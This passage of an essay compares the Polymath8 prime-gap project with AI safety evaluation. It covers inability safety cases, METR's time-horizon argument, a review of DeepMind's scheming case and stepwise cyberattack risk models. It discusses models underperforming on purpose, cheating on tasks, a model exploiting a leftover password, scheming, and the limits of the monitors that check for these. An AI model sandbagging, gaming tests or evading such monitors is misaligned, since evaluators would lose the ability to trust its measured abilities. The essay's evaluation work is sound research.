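Zhang wrote that his result was "of course, not optimal" and that finding the smallest possible value was "an open problem that will not be discussed in this paper". Granville (2015), in *Primes in intervals of bounded length*, credits Polymath8 with taking more care over several of Zhang's difficult arguments and making his techniques more powerful and simpler.

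Polymath8 started in June 2013 rather than in 2005 because nobody had a bound to lower until Zhang completed the argument. Other kinds of collaboration can start without a proved result. The first Polymath project, in 2009, began with a rough strategy for a new proof of a known theorem.

### Arguing that a model is unable to cause harm

The closest thing to an upper bound in AI evaluation is an inability argument, which tries to show that a model couldn't cause a particular harm even without any safeguards. It is one type of safety case, a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated setting. Operators of nuclear plants and railways have used safety cases for years. According to *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (Balesni, Hobbhahn and colleagues, 2024), AI developers in 2024 were relying mainly on inability arguments to support the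 safety of their models.

*Safety Cases* (Clymer et al., 2024) sets out the usual form of the argument. A red team identifies ways to misuse the model to cause harm, then designs proxy tasks, which are simpler tests that a model should pass if it could carry out those strategies. Evaluators fine-tune the model on the tasks, and it still fails them. To conclude that the model is safe, the developer must also assume that fine-tuning reliably brings out the ability, that later changes to the model won't add that ability, and that the red team is about as good at finding strategies as real users will be.

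In *Safety case template for frontier AI*, Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024) worked this out in detail for cyberattacks. In their main example, the developer wants to show that a model can't help a person without security training attack critical infrastructure as well as a "cybersecurity apprentice" could. The proxy tasks are capture-the-flag challenges, in which the player must break into a system and find a hidden string of characters. The table shows the main premises and the support each would have.

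| Premise | Proposed support | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional and novel attacks together cover all cyberattacks | None needed, since a novel attack is one that isn't conventional | True by definition |
| The developer would notice novel attacks after release and respond in time | Monitoring and an emergency plan | Judged |
| The chosen scenarios include the easiest ways to cause serious harm | Expert advice and outside review | Judged |
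| A model that fails the proxy tasks would also fail to help in a real attack | Experiments and expert opinion | Partly measured, partly judged |
| The pass mark separates novices from apprentices | Trials with people of known skill | Partly measured, partly judged |
| Nothing else about the choice of tasks matters | None | No proof |
| The model scored below the pass mark | Test results | Measured |
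| The evaluators' elicitation was good enough for the attacker in question | Fine-tuning, records and outside review | Judged |
| The model didn't underperform on purpose | Fine-tuning and trends across similar models | Judged |
| There is no other reason why the tests might miss an ability | None | No proof |

Only one premise has a purely mathematical justification, and it isn't about the model. The test score is the only premise that is fully measured, and everything that connects it to a real attack depends at least partly on judgment. Goemans and colleagues acknowledge that some of their claims could turn out to be false, and they call uncertainty about whether the analysis is complete "perhaps the core challenge" for such cases.

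They also point out that their template treats each claim as either true or false, and suggest attaching probabilities instead. If the nine premises that aren't true by definition were independent and each had a 95% chance of being true, the chance that all nine were true would be only 63%. So a safety case usually becomes weaker with every premise it needs, whereas a proof can have hundreds of steps without losing any certainty, provided each step is valid.

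### METR's case for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max

In November 2025 METR made an inability argument with an explicit numerical ceiling. It covered OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and the models OpenAI might develop over the following six months. METR argued that, if progress stayed on trend, these models were unlikely to speed up AI researchers more than tenfold, or to acquire resources and evade shutdown well enough to survive on their own.

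METR measured the model's 50% time horizon at 2 hours 42 minutes, with a 95% interval from 75 to 350 minutes. It then estimated how fast the horizons of OpenAI's models had been growing and projected that growth forward. Allowing for the possibility that OpenAI had an equally capable model internally 60 days earlier, METR took the 97.5th percentile of its projections, which gave a worst case of 13 hours 25 minutes by April 2026. It settled on 20 hours as a cautious upper limit, partly on the basis of confidential information from OpenAI.

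METR then judged that a model with a 20-hour horizon would not be dangerous, in part because a tenfold speed-up would require almost complete automation of engineering work. If people still had to review and correct the model's code, that alone would probably take more than a tenth of the time they would need to write it themselves, at least in some areas. This argument is sensible but informal, and METR had no experiment showing where the danger level was.

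Several other premises came from OpenAI, which told METR that it hadn't artificially suppressed relevant abilities and had shared any elicitation techniques known to improve performance drastically. METR assumed these statements were true and said it had not verified them. It also used an AI monitor and human reviewers to check 81 transcripts for signs that the model was holding back, and found none. The monitor had caught 79% of artificial examples in an earlier test. METR acknowledged that it had no great way to rule out deliberate underperformance, and that a breakthrough or an especially large increase in computing power could break the trend.

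METR's argument has some of the openness that made Zhang's useful, because a reader can change an input and follow the effect. METR had counted runs in which the model cheated as failures, and it had found apparent faults in seven tasks. When it instead counted the successful cheats as successes and dropped those tasks, the horizon rose to about 5 hours 15 minutes, with an interval from 2 to 17.4 hours. METR still considered this far from concerning. But if the worst-case projection rose in the same proportion, it would reach about 26 hours, above the 20-hour limit.

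Later results used up much of the remaining margin. METR's March 2026 estimate of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 came close to the projected worst case a month early, although the projection covered only OpenAI's models and METR had since changed its set of tasks. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it found that the measured horizon depended heavily on how it detected and treated cheating, so by then even the measured premise involved a good deal of judgment.

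### An outside review of Google DeepMind's case

Google DeepMind published a more formal inability case in 2025 for its model Gemini 2.5 Pro. It concerned scheming, in which a model covertly pursues goals that its developers didn't intend. DeepMind argued that a model could cause severe harm by scheming only if it were as stealthy as the most skilled humans and had situational awareness, a basic understanding of its own circumstances. DeepMind then used tests to argue that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked the required abilities.

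Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues spent about four person-months examining this argument for *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026). They praised DeepMind for stating it so explicitly, which helped them find its weak points. For example, the need for exceptional stealth rested on the claim that people under ordinary workplace oversight can't cause severe harm. DeepMind offered little evidence for this claim, and the reviewers found counterexamples. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. In 2012 a software error at the trading firm Knight Capital led to 45 minutes of mistaken orders and losses of more than $460 million.

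The Knight Capital loss was below the reviewers' $1 billion threshold for severe harm, but the CrowdStrike outage was well above it, with estimated losses of at least $2 billion in the UK alone. Neither incident required stealth, because ordinary controls failed to stop a single bad change. A model with access to important systems might therefore cause severe harm with less stealth than DeepMind assumed.

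The test results were also less informative than they first appeared. Barrett and colleagues found moderate support for the claim that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked top human-level stealth on DeepMind's own tasks, but only weak support for the same claim about actual use. They reached the same two verdicts on situational awareness. They also noted that DeepMind had no proof that the model wasn't underperforming on purpose. It was unclear whether DeepMind used the safety case to decide on release or wrote it only as research.

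In this review, as in the early work on Zhang's paper, outsiders could read a written argument and find the weak steps. When Lewko replaced a crude estimate, the rest of the proof still held and the bound improved. Barrett and colleagues, however, had no formula for calculating how much of the conclusion still held after they challenged the premise about stealth.

### What a first bound would need

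Inability arguments are becoming harder to make as models improve. In its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026), OpenAI treats all three models as having High capability in cybersecurity and in biological and chemical risk, and relies on safeguards in those areas. It still places the models below the High threshold for AI self-improvement. Anthropic argued in February that the risk of catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research and development was very low, but METR, in its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, did not think Anthropic had adequately supported this. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* says that current tests are "not yet sufficient to rule out a given harmful capability".

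A developer can sometimes show that a model can't do something without relying on tests. For example, Balesni and colleagues say the design and training data of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, are enough to conclude that it can't process audio. But this works because GPT-2 has no way to take in sound, and a model that can write code has no equally obvious limitation that would keep it from attacking networks. Balesni and colleagues add that a highly autonomous system might acquire the tools it lacks.

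In some respects, today's inability cases are closer to the position of Goldston, Pintz and Yıldırım in 2005 than to Zhang's in 2013, because their conclusions follow only if certain unproved premises are true. But the number theorists were missing one premise, and they had stated it exactly, so Zhang could look for a weaker version he could prove and check that it was still enough. Inability cases depend on premises such as "the evaluators elicited the model's abilities adequately", which is too vague for anyone to do the same.

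Evaluators could at least put a number in that premise. Suppose the best result anyone has obtained for $100,000 on the ten-step simulated break-in is six steps. A developer might assume that no method costing up to $1 million would add more than two steps, so C(M) for that budget would be at most eight. The assumption might be wrong, and a single method within that budget that got the model through nine steps would refute it. Meanwhile, other people could look for such a method, or for evidence that the allowance could safely be reduced from two steps to one.

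## Splitting the argument into parts that can be improved separately

Zhang's proof works in stages, and each stage needs only one or two numbers from the stage before it. In Polymath8a, the first phase of the project, participants could therefore improve one stage while others worked on the rest. The chain looks like this:

Type I, II and III estimates → condition on (ϖ, δ) → tuple length k → tuple width H.

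The last number, H, is an upper bound on H_1. AI evaluators could similarly try splitting a harm such as a cyberattack into steps and asking different experts to bound each one.

### How the estimates lead to a bound

Zhang used a single number, ϖ, to limit both d, which could go up to x^(1/2 + 2ϖ), and its prime factors, which could go up to x^ϖ. The project used a separate number, δ, for the second limit because the two limits have different effects. A larger ϖ leads to a smaller k. A smaller δ makes d easier to split, which helps the proof, but also discards more divisors.

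Nobody knows how to prove directly that primes are evenly spread for such d. The proof instead rewrites the count of primes as a combination of counts of products, much as one can count the primes up to 100 by starting with all the numbers and taking away the products. It then sorts the products by the sizes of their factors. *New equidistribution estimates of Zhang type* (2014), the paper on the project's first phase, distinguishes three cases, illustrated here for x = 10^12:

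- Type I: two factors of moderately different sizes, such as one near 10^5 and one near 10^7.
- Type II: two factors of almost the same size, both near 10^6.
- Type III: three factors that run smoothly through the whole numbers in a range, such as three near 10^4, times a fairly small factor with irregular weights.

The project could use a pair (ϖ, δ) only if all three estimates held for it. If the Type I and II estimates worked up to ϖ = 1/100 but the Type III estimate only up to 1/350, the limit would be 1/350. Strengthening the weakest estimate therefore had the most effect. Participants could also move the border between Type I and Type III products to relieve whichever estimate was weaker.

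The next stage turns ϖ into k. In the formula for the average number of primes in a shifted tuple, the last factor, 2θ, equals 1 + 4ϖ. With the weights of Goldston, Pintz and Yıldırım and the best choice of ℓ, the average exceeds 1 when

(1 + 1/√k)² < 1 + 4ϖ.

For Zhang's ϖ = 1/1168, the smallest such k is 341,640, which matches Morrison's entry for 3 June 2013 in the project's table of records. Two days later, participants replaced the power of the logarithm in the weights with a better function, found by solving an optimization problem. That lowered k to 34,429 without any new information about primes.

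The last stage is to find a narrow admissible tuple with k members. Its width is roughly k log k, so H falls slightly faster than k does.

### Five groups

By the second week of June, Tao and a few others had read all of Zhang's paper, and the participants had formed five loosely connected groups.

| Group | Task | Main tools |
|---|---|---|
| Type I and II | Strengthen these two estimates | Standard methods of analytic number theory |
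| Type III | Strengthen this estimate | Results that depend on Deligne's work |
| Combination | Turn the three estimates into a condition on (ϖ, δ) | Combinatorics |
| Sieve | Turn the condition into a value of k | Sieve weights and optimization |
| Tuples | Find a narrow admissible tuple with k members | Computer search |

In Polymath, Tao compares this arrangement to "a sort of factory production line". When someone improved a Type I estimate, the combination group worked out the new condition, the sieve group used it to lower k, and the tuple group updated H. For several weeks the figures improved daily.

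The groups could rely on each other's results because a theorem linked each group's result to the next group's work. For example, the sieve group had a theorem that gave a valid k for any allowed pair (ϖ, δ). They needed to know which pairs were allowed to use it, but they didn't need to follow the proof that the primes were evenly spread.

Splitting the argument let people contribute who knew only part of the subject. Zhang's techniques were well outside the main area of Andrew Sutherland, a research scientist at MIT, but he recognized the search for narrow tuples as an almost self-contained problem suited to algorithms he had used before. The first full write-up was 163 pages long, and Tao remarked that no participant had needed to absorb all of it during the research.

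By the end of June, software passed most results from one part of the argument to the next. A few lines of code converted any improvement in the three estimates into the best available condition on (ϖ, δ), and a few more computed k from that condition. An online database held the narrowest known tuple for each k up to 5,000, and several participants competed to add narrower ones.

The parts were not completely independent, though. The sieve calculation had an error term that shrank exponentially as k grew, so it was negligible while k was large. When better estimates brought k down to around 6,000, the error began to matter. Pintz, who had been following the project, found a more efficient way to truncate the sieve, which almost eliminated the error and allowed k to keep falling.

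### Tracing the records

The table follows several records through the chain. Where two figures are approximate, participants were still correcting small errors at the time.

| Date in 2013 | Condition | k | H | Main source of the gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 June | ϖ = δ = 1/1168 | 34,429 | 387,974 | Sieve group |
| 15 June | 348ϖ + 68δ < 1 | 6,329 | 60,830 | Type III group |
| 19 June | Unchanged | about 5,450 | about 53,800 | Pintz's work on the sieve |
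| 21 June | 148ϖ + 33δ < 1 | 1,467 | 12,042 | Type I and II group |
| 27 July | 600ϖ + 180δ < 7 | 632 | 4,680 | Mainly better Type I estimates |

On 14 June, k was 22,949 and H was 248,898. The next day Tao made better use of the small irregular factor in the Type III products. If we ignore δ, this raised the limit on ϖ from 1/828 to 1/348. Gergely Harcos and a participant with the username v08ltu worked out that k could now be 6,329, and Sutherland found a tuple of width 60,830. Within three days, others had reduced the width for the same k to 60,740. The new Type III estimate cut H to about a quarter of its previous value, and the further search for tuples cut it by less than 0.2%.

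The next large gain came from the Type I and II group. On 20 June Tao used the fact that d splits into smaller factors to improve the bounds on some of the sums in these estimates, which raised the limit on ϖ to 1/148. By the next day v08ltu had confirmed the condition and calculated k = 1,467. The tuple of that size, with width 12,042, came from Thomas Engelsma, who had computed many narrow tuples over a decade earlier and gave the project access to his database.

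With the improved sieve weights, k is roughly proportional to ϖ^(−3/2), so raising ϖ from 1/348 to 1/148 should divide k by about 3.6. In practice, k fell from about 5,450 to 1,467, a factor of 3.7, and H fell by a factor of about 4.5. Participants could thus estimate how much a better ϖ would reduce k before they worked out the details.

H fell easily at first, dropping about 150-fold from 30 May to 5 June, mostly because participants removed waste from Zhang's calculations. The fivefold drop between 15 and 21 June required new estimates. Progress then slowed, and lowering the provisional figure by a third, from 6,966 on 27 June to 4,680, took another month.

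By then the Type II and III estimates were no longer the main obstacle. Étienne Fouvry, Emmanuel Kowalski, Philippe Michel and Paul Nelson had given the project a simpler and stronger method for Type III. The remaining gains had to come from Type I, where participants combined theory that grew out of Deligne's work with an existing technique for sums over numbers with many factors. In October they found one more possible improvement, but it would have lowered H only to about 4,422.

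Because the parts were separate, participants could also measure how much a single part contributed. In late July Tao worked out the bound without Deligne's theorems. The condition became 168ϖ + 48δ < 1, which gave k = 1,788 and H = 14,994. Using Deligne's theorems therefore reduced the bound by a factor of about three, and a reader who couldn't check that part of the argument could still rely on the weaker bound.

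### Splitting a cyberattack into steps

A criminal attacking a company's network usually has to find a flaw, exploit it, move through the network and cause damage. Different people could study each step, since an expert on software flaws may know little about how companies protect their backups.

Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, built nine models of this kind, for attacks ranging from simple phishing to espionage by states. Each model has the form

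expected annual harm = number of attackers × attempts per attacker per year × chance of success × damage per success.

They divided the chance of success into steps using MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of 14 attacker tactics. One model covers ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized businesses by criminal groups of about ten people. The table shows their estimates for attackers who get no significant help from AI.

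| Step | Most likely chance of success | 5th to 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| Get into the network | 60% | 25–90% |
| Run malicious code | 50% | 20–90% |
| Gain higher privileges | 70% | 25–90% |
| Explore the network | 85% | 70–95% |
| Move to other machines | 65% | 50–80% |
| Collect data | 90% | 75–95% |
| Control the malware remotely | 90% | 80–100% |
| Send the data out | 85% | 70–90% |
| Encrypt files and disable backups | 80% | 60–90% |

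The model also has two preparatory steps, which Murray and colleagues treated as certain to succeed. Multiplying the most likely values gives a 6.4% chance that an attempt succeeds. If ten groups each make 200 attempts a year and each success does about $0.8 million in damage, the expected harm is about $102 million a year.

They then estimated how much AI would change each number. Nine cybersecurity experts did this for the ransomware model, and a language model playing five experts did it for all nine models. With the AI available in October 2025, the simulated experts' most likely value rose from 60% to 66% for getting into the network and from 50% to 61% for running malicious code. Their range for expected annual harm was about $9 million to $1.7 billion. The human experts expected much larger increases in risk, in some cases more than ten times as large.

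Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on the exact figures, but argue that published numbers help experts pinpoint where they disagree. Polymath8a shared this advantage. Someone with better data on backups can correct the last row of the table without redoing the other eight.

However, the entries are best guesses, so their product is not an upper bound. Multiplying the nine 95th-percentile values instead raises the chance of success from 6.4% to 43%. It's unlikely that all nine true values are that high, unless the experts made the same mistake throughout. But a developer who wanted a cautious figure would have to explain why that couldn't happen.

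### Multiplying four steps

Suppose evaluators could somehow establish real upper bounds for the four steps of a simpler attack: finding a flaw, exploiting it, moving through the network and causing damage. Call the successful completion of these steps A, B, C and D. The chain rule of probability gives

P(all four) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B) × P(D given A, B and C).

If each factor is at most 0.3, the chance of a complete attack is at most 0.3^4 = 0.0081, or less than 1%. This bound holds even if the steps aren't independent, because each factor is the probability that a step succeeds given that the earlier ones did.

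Now suppose the evaluators know only that the overall probability of each step is at most 0.3. They might have tested the steps separately, giving the model whatever access it needed to begin each one. A complete attack can't be more likely than its least likely step, so

P(all four) ≤ min(P(A), P(B), P(C), P(D)) ≤ 0.3.

No better bound follows from this information. Suppose 300 of 1,000 companies have poor security and the rest have good security. If the model succeeds at every step against the poorly secured companies and fails at every step against the others, its success rate is 30% on each separate test and also 30% on the complete attack, about 37 times the bound of 0.0081.

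The difference also affects how people can work together. In the first case, lowering the limit on one step from 0.3 to 0.2 reduces the bound for the whole attack from 0.0081 to 0.0054, and lowering another from 0.3 to 0.25 reduces it to 0.0045. In the second case, the first improvement reduces the bound from 0.3 to 0.2 and the second doesn't change it. Separate results can be multiplied only when the links between the steps are established, and Polymath8a had theorems for those links.

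The bound of 0.0081, even if valid, applies only to a single attempt. If a group makes 200 independent attempts in a year, as in the ransomware model, its chance of at least one success could be as high as 80%. A stronger AI model may also make several steps of the attack more likely to succeed. If all four limits rise from 0.3 to 0.45, the bound for the whole attack becomes about five times as large.

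Each limit must also cover every way of completing the step. An attacker might get into a network through a software flaw or by tricking an employee. If each route has at most a 30% chance of working, the chance that at least one works is at most 51% when the routes are independent, and at most 60% when nothing is known about how they are related. An evaluator who tested only the software flaw would not have a limit for the whole step.

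### Checking the links

Murray and colleagues asked their experts for the probability of each step given success in the previous one. These probabilities are enough for the chain rule if nobody can reach a step without completing all the earlier ones. But their model treats each step as a success or failure, which they acknowledge leaves out some connections between steps. An attacker who researches a target well will probably do better at later steps than one who researches it badly, even though both completed the research.

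Another link connects the AI tests to the steps. Murray and colleagues used scores on two sets of security exercises to estimate how much AI would help. For moving between machines, they found neither set ideal, so they relied on the one with a few tasks involving several servers. The experts had to judge what success on those tasks meant for a real network.

*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) applies a similar approach to AI-enabled phishing. It uses a Bayesian network, as Murray and colleagues did. This is a diagram in which each variable has a table of probabilities that depend on other variables. For example, the chance that an attack succeeds can depend on how convincing the model's messages are. The diagram shows each assumed link, so others can question it, but the probabilities still need evidence.

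One way to test a chain is to compare its product with the result of a complete attack. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) report both figures in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*. They took step probabilities from the ransomware model, left out two of the steps, and got a product of 0.084. In a simulated attack on a corporate network, Anthropic's Mythos Preview completed all 32 steps in six of ten attempts, a rate of 0.60. Anterola and colleagues describe these as two estimates of the same quantity and leave the sevenfold difference as an open question.

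The two figures differ partly because they describe different situations. The step probabilities are for human criminals without useful AI who attack a variety of small businesses, while 0.60 is the success rate of one AI model on one simulated network. The gap therefore shows that the borrowed step probabilities are wrong for Mythos Preview on that network, but it doesn't show that the chain rule failed or that the steps depend on each other unexpectedly. To produce 0.60, the seven uncertain steps would need an average success rate of about 93%, and the borrowed values range from 50% to 90%.

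Chance is unlikely to explain the difference. With six successes in ten attempts, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.26 to 0.88, well above 0.084. Anterola and colleagues also varied the two steps they considered most important for the simulated attack, moving between machines and sending data out, but the product ranged only from about 0.05 to 0.12.

The choice between 0.60 and 0.084 greatly changes the estimated harm. Anterola and colleagues used 0.60 to estimate the extra harm if anyone could use Mythos Preview through a public service, and got $12 billion a year for ransomware against large companies. With 0.084 and the same other assumptions, the estimate would be about $1.7 billion. They present their harm figures as illustrations of the method, since many of the inputs are their own assumptions.

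Evaluators could measure the links by having each team start where the previous one finished. If a model finds a usable flaw in 30 of 100 test networks, the second team would test it on those 30, with the access and information it had gained, rather than on a network of their own. But if about 30% of attempts succeed at each step, only nine networks remain for the third step and about three for the fourth and last, too few for a useful estimate. The evaluators would need to start with about 1,100 networks to have 30 left for the last step.

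## Keeping a public record and sharing the credit

Polymath8's five groups shared results through blog comments and a public table of records, with no manager to pass them along. The mathematician Timothy Gowers had proposed this way of working on his blog four years earlier, on 27 January 2009. He suggested that many people work on a research problem together in public, each adding small contributions. Mathematicians usually collaborate privately and in small groups.

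Gowers chose the density Hales–Jewett theorem, which concerns lines in a many-dimensional version of noughts and crosses. The only known proof was difficult, and he wanted a more elementary one. Over 37 days, 27 people wrote about 800 comments totalling 170,000 words, according to an article by Gowers and Michael Nielsen quoted in Open Access News' *More on the Polymath project* (2009). By then they had a convincing outline, which took about six more months to write up. They signed the results D.H.J. Polymath, using the initials of "Density Hales-Jewett", according to the Heidelberg Laureate Forum's *Doing maths on the internet*.

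### The working rules

Later projects followed the polymath blog's *General polymath rules*. Each project has a research thread for new ideas, a discussion thread for managing the work and answering newcomers' questions, and a wiki for settled results and long calculations. An ideal comment is a "quantum of progress", one new insight that others can absorb quickly, which may be that an approach fails. Participants should post as soon as somebody else could take over from them, even if the idea is tentative or wrong. Anyone who plans to think about a problem alone for a long time should tell the others, who may be able to save them effort.

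The blog also let readers mark comments as "useful" or "needs work" with a thumbs up or down. Some readers used the thumbs simply to show approval or dislike, so Tao replaced them with a tick and a cross.

The rules recommend announcing a project well in advance, but Polymath8 began unplanned. In early June 2013, participants agreed to treat Morrison's blog post of 30 May as the project's first thread, and by late November they had opened 23 more. At the busiest time they posted about fifty comments a day. When a thread grew too long, its host summarized the progress and started a new one. From 27 June, people could also submit narrow tuples directly to the online database.

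### The table of records

Each row of the project's table of records had a date, the latest values of ϖ, k and H, and comments on how participants had obtained them. The name of the person responsible appeared beside each value. Participants also used a set of marks to show how far a reader should trust a number.

| Mark | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| ? | Unconfirmed or conditional | k = 34,429 on 5 June, at first without a check on one error term |
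| ?? | Theoretical limit of an analysis, not a claimed record | H = 4,428 on 3 October |
| * | An earlier, independent result is at least as good | Pintz's H = 2,530,338 on 9 June |
| # | Doesn't rely on Deligne's theorems | H = 14,950 on 17 August |
| [EH] | Depends on the Elliott–Halberstam conjecture | H = 16, from 2005 |
| Strikethrough | Relied on a calculation that participants later retracted | Values from early June |
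| Bold | Best unconditional bound in which participants had high confidence | The current record |

A value could carry several marks. When Maynard announced a bound of 700 in a talk on 23 October, participants entered it with a ? to show that nobody had confirmed it and a # to show that its proof, if correct, did not need the hardest theorems in Zhang's. By 19 November the bound was 600 and no longer had a question mark.

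The double question mark distinguished hoped-for bounds from proved ones. On 21 November someone combined the project's work on the distribution of primes with Maynard's method, ignored one parameter, and got 356. Without the mark, a reader might have taken this for a proved bound. The project's work and Maynard's method turned out to be hard to combine, and the bound of 246 came mainly from improving Maynard's method itself. Participants also recorded failures, such as an attempt on 16 June to make one step more efficient, with the comment "unfortunately, it did not work".

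### A retraction in June 2013

On 7 June participants entered new values based on Pintz's preprint, but they soon found two problems in it. When dividing one formula by another, Pintz had written an exponent as 3a/2 instead of −5a/2, which affected the numbers in the rest of the paper. He had also relied on an earlier paper he wrote with Motohashi to show that the discarded divisors mattered little. There they had estimated one sum as if it contained a much smaller factor than it did, so the exponential saving they claimed wasn't justified.

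Participants struck out the affected values and gave the reason in the comments column. On the same wiki page, they listed the errors in each paper by page number, including ten in Zhang's, most of them misprints. The bound that remained for 7 June was 387,534, the width of a tuple for the older value k = 34,429. Participants had found that value without Pintz's preprint, so the retraction didn't affect it.

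By 8 June they had confirmed a corrected value of k, 26,024, and Sutherland had found a tuple of width 286,224. Three days later they discovered another problem, in the calculation of k. On 12 June they avoided it with a better argument that gave k = 22,949 and a width of 249,180. Five days after the retracted entries, the bound was more than a third lower than before. Pintz and Motohashi corrected their papers in later versions.

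### Who took part and why

Tao estimated that Polymath8 had "perhaps a dozen or two active participants", while many more people followed it online. Kowalski, who helped improve the Type III estimate, thought the project resembled an ordinary collaboration more than the mass effort Gowers had imagined, except that anyone could join at any time.

Research on other Polymath projects also found that a few people did most of the writing. Cranshaw and Kittur (2011), in *The polymath project*, found that a small percentage of users had written most of the content, but that almost all had contributed something highly influential. *Internet Collaboration on Extremely Difficult Problems*, by Kloumann, Tan and colleagues, found that activity was substantially more concentrated in the research projects than in "mini-polymaths", which used the same format to solve International Mathematical Olympiad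 problems.

Kloumann and her coauthors also tested whether software could pick out the comments participants had marked as highlights. It did better than chance and about as well as graduate students in applied mathematics. The text of a comment was a better guide than the replies to it. An organizer could therefore get some help from software in finding the important comments, but couldn't count on other participants to react to them.

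In Polymath, the participants' retrospective, several people describe how the falling bound drew them in. Tao was in the middle of a project that he expected to take months or years, whereas ten minutes of work on the bound might give him the world record, if only briefly. He ended up shelving the other project. Sutherland spent most of his summer searching for tuples. Maynard liked having a clear measure of progress and could work in short bursts while travelling.

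Other participants had different reasons. Gergely Harcos had just learned that his grant proposals would be rejected and wanted a break from his main research. He checked arguments line by line, as a sort of early referee. Philippe Michel thought that without the project, he and his colleagues would probably have forgotten about their technical improvement to the Type III estimate and never published it. The project thus preserved results that were too small or too specialized for a separate paper.

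Participants also had to accept making mistakes in front of a large audience. Harcos posted several "proofs" of an inequality that turned out to be false. Pace Nielsen, then an assistant professor, was surprised when colleagues said they were impressed by his bravery. Maynard hadn't realized how many mathematicians were reading, and thought this had made him more willing to post half-formed ideas. He believed some of those were more useful than finished ones would have been a few days later.

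### Credit

The polymath rules call for a shared pseudonym because nobody could objectively measure each person's contribution. The pseudonym avoids arguments over the order of names, but it is a problem for people who need publications to get a job. Nielsen didn't yet have tenure, and he doubted that a tenure committee would treat his work on the project as co-authorship. Maynard had no permanent position and knew that hiring committees might give him little credit. Both thought the work was worth it, but advised other junior researchers to consider the possible effect on their careers.

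Maynard was better protected than most contributors because he and Tao had agreed to publish their versions of the new method separately before joining forces, so he already had credit for the bound of 600. A student who supplied one useful lemma would have had only the blog comments as evidence. In 2017 a supervisor raised this problem on the polymath blog, after two people who had benefited from a project's discussion published a paper with the same title as the project. Tao replied that every comment has a public timestamp, so contributors can prove who had an idea first, and that experts who follow a project do notice who contributes. The timestamps help to settle disputes, but a hiring committee is unlikely to read several hundred comments.

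CrowdMath, a program that MIT PRIMES and the Art of Problem Solving launched in 2016 on the Polymath model, offers a partial solution. The dataset described in *CrowdMath* (2026) labels each post by its role, such as starting the discussion that led to a proof, asking a useful question, or claiming a proof with a significant error. These labels record kinds of work that a list of authors leaves out, though they don't measure how much a contribution was worth.

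When Tao and others proposed making Polymath8 official, some people objected that such a prominent effort might intimidate mathematicians outside the project and keep them away from the problem. Supporters replied that Zhang's result would attract a crowd anyway and that the project's narrow aim left room for other work. Tao later cited six preprints that extended Zhang's theorem in other directions and two, by Pintz and Maynard, that improved on the project's bound.

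Maynard's account weakens this reply. He had intended to stay away from anything close to the project to avoid competing with it, and he found his method when he went back to ideas from several months earlier. So the project put off at least one person, who went on to beat its record by a factor of almost eight. We can't tell from a count of published papers how many others stayed away.

### Why Polymath8 succeeded

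Sutherland names four features that made the problem suitable. It was famous enough to attract people, it had a clear goal and a way to measure small advances, it split into fairly independent parts, and Tao could see the whole picture and organize the work. He thinks these were enough in this case, though they may not all have been necessary. Tao had similarly written on the polymath blog in 2009 that "engaged leadership is quite important".

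Other projects show that a good leader and a clear goal don't guarantee success. Tao also helped run Polymath4, whose participants wanted a faster way to find large primes without relying on chance. They published a modest partial result but didn't beat the fastest known method. Polymath7 was about the hot spots conjecture, which implies that the hottest point of an insulated triangular plate eventually moves to the edge. The project started well and then stalled, although another mathematician later used some of its ideas, with permission, in a separate paper.

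Polymath12 took up Rota's basis conjecture, a problem about rearranging sets of vectors. In 2018 other researchers made a large advance, but still described the conjecture as "wide open" in an abstract quoted on the polymath blog. Participants in Polymath14 solved a problem about measuring size in groups within five days of starting, according to the Polymath wiki.

Sutherland's list omits what was probably the most important condition, that Zhang had already supplied a complete proof to work on. Participants in the stalled projects needed a new idea before they had anything to improve. Niki Kittur gave another reason such projects have remained rare. In Inverse's *Dream Teams*, he called the early success "a bit of a perfect storm" because it came when people happened to be trying out new ways to collaborate online.

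### A table for capability results

AI evaluators could keep a similar table for the ten-step simulated break-in. The entries below are invented and all concern one frozen model, M.

| Entry | Claim about C(M) | Method and cost | Status | Expires |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | At least 4 steps | Public tools, ten attempts, $500 | A second evaluator confirmed it | Never |
| B | At least 7 steps | New tools, $5,000 | Retracted: M found a password that the testers had left in a file | – |
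| C | At least 6 steps | Fine-tuning, $100,000 | Unconfirmed | Never |
| D | At most 8 steps for methods costing up to $1 million | None, inferred from C | Conditional: assumes that no such method adds more than 2 steps to C | After six months |

Some of the marks from the prime-gap table would carry over directly. C would get a question mark, and D would get a label for its assumption. Evaluators could also adapt the # mark to show that a result doesn't rely on private information from the developer, since such a result would be easier for outsiders to check.

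Mathematicians never needed expiry dates for their upper bounds, but the table would, because new elicitation methods could make D's assumption false. METR's argument about OpenAI's models had a similar limit of six months.

Retractions would also need more care. When participants withdrew a prime-gap value, they went back to a larger bound, which was weaker but still true. Suppose evaluators retract entry C, so that A's four steps become the best result. If they still set the upper bound by adding two steps to the best result, it would fall from eight to six, and M would look safer because they had lost evidence. They should instead treat D as unsupported until someone makes a new argument for it. Each entry should therefore list the entries it depends on.

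Evaluators should record failures as well as successes. D becomes more believable if they spend another $400,000 trying to beat six steps and fail, but not if nobody has tried. Recording such attempts would be the hardest part of maintaining a capability table, because a single entry might require weeks of work and expensive computing, whereas Tao could try an idea about primes in ten minutes. People with less money could still check the records of runs for cheating or find faults in the tasks.

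### Current reporting standards

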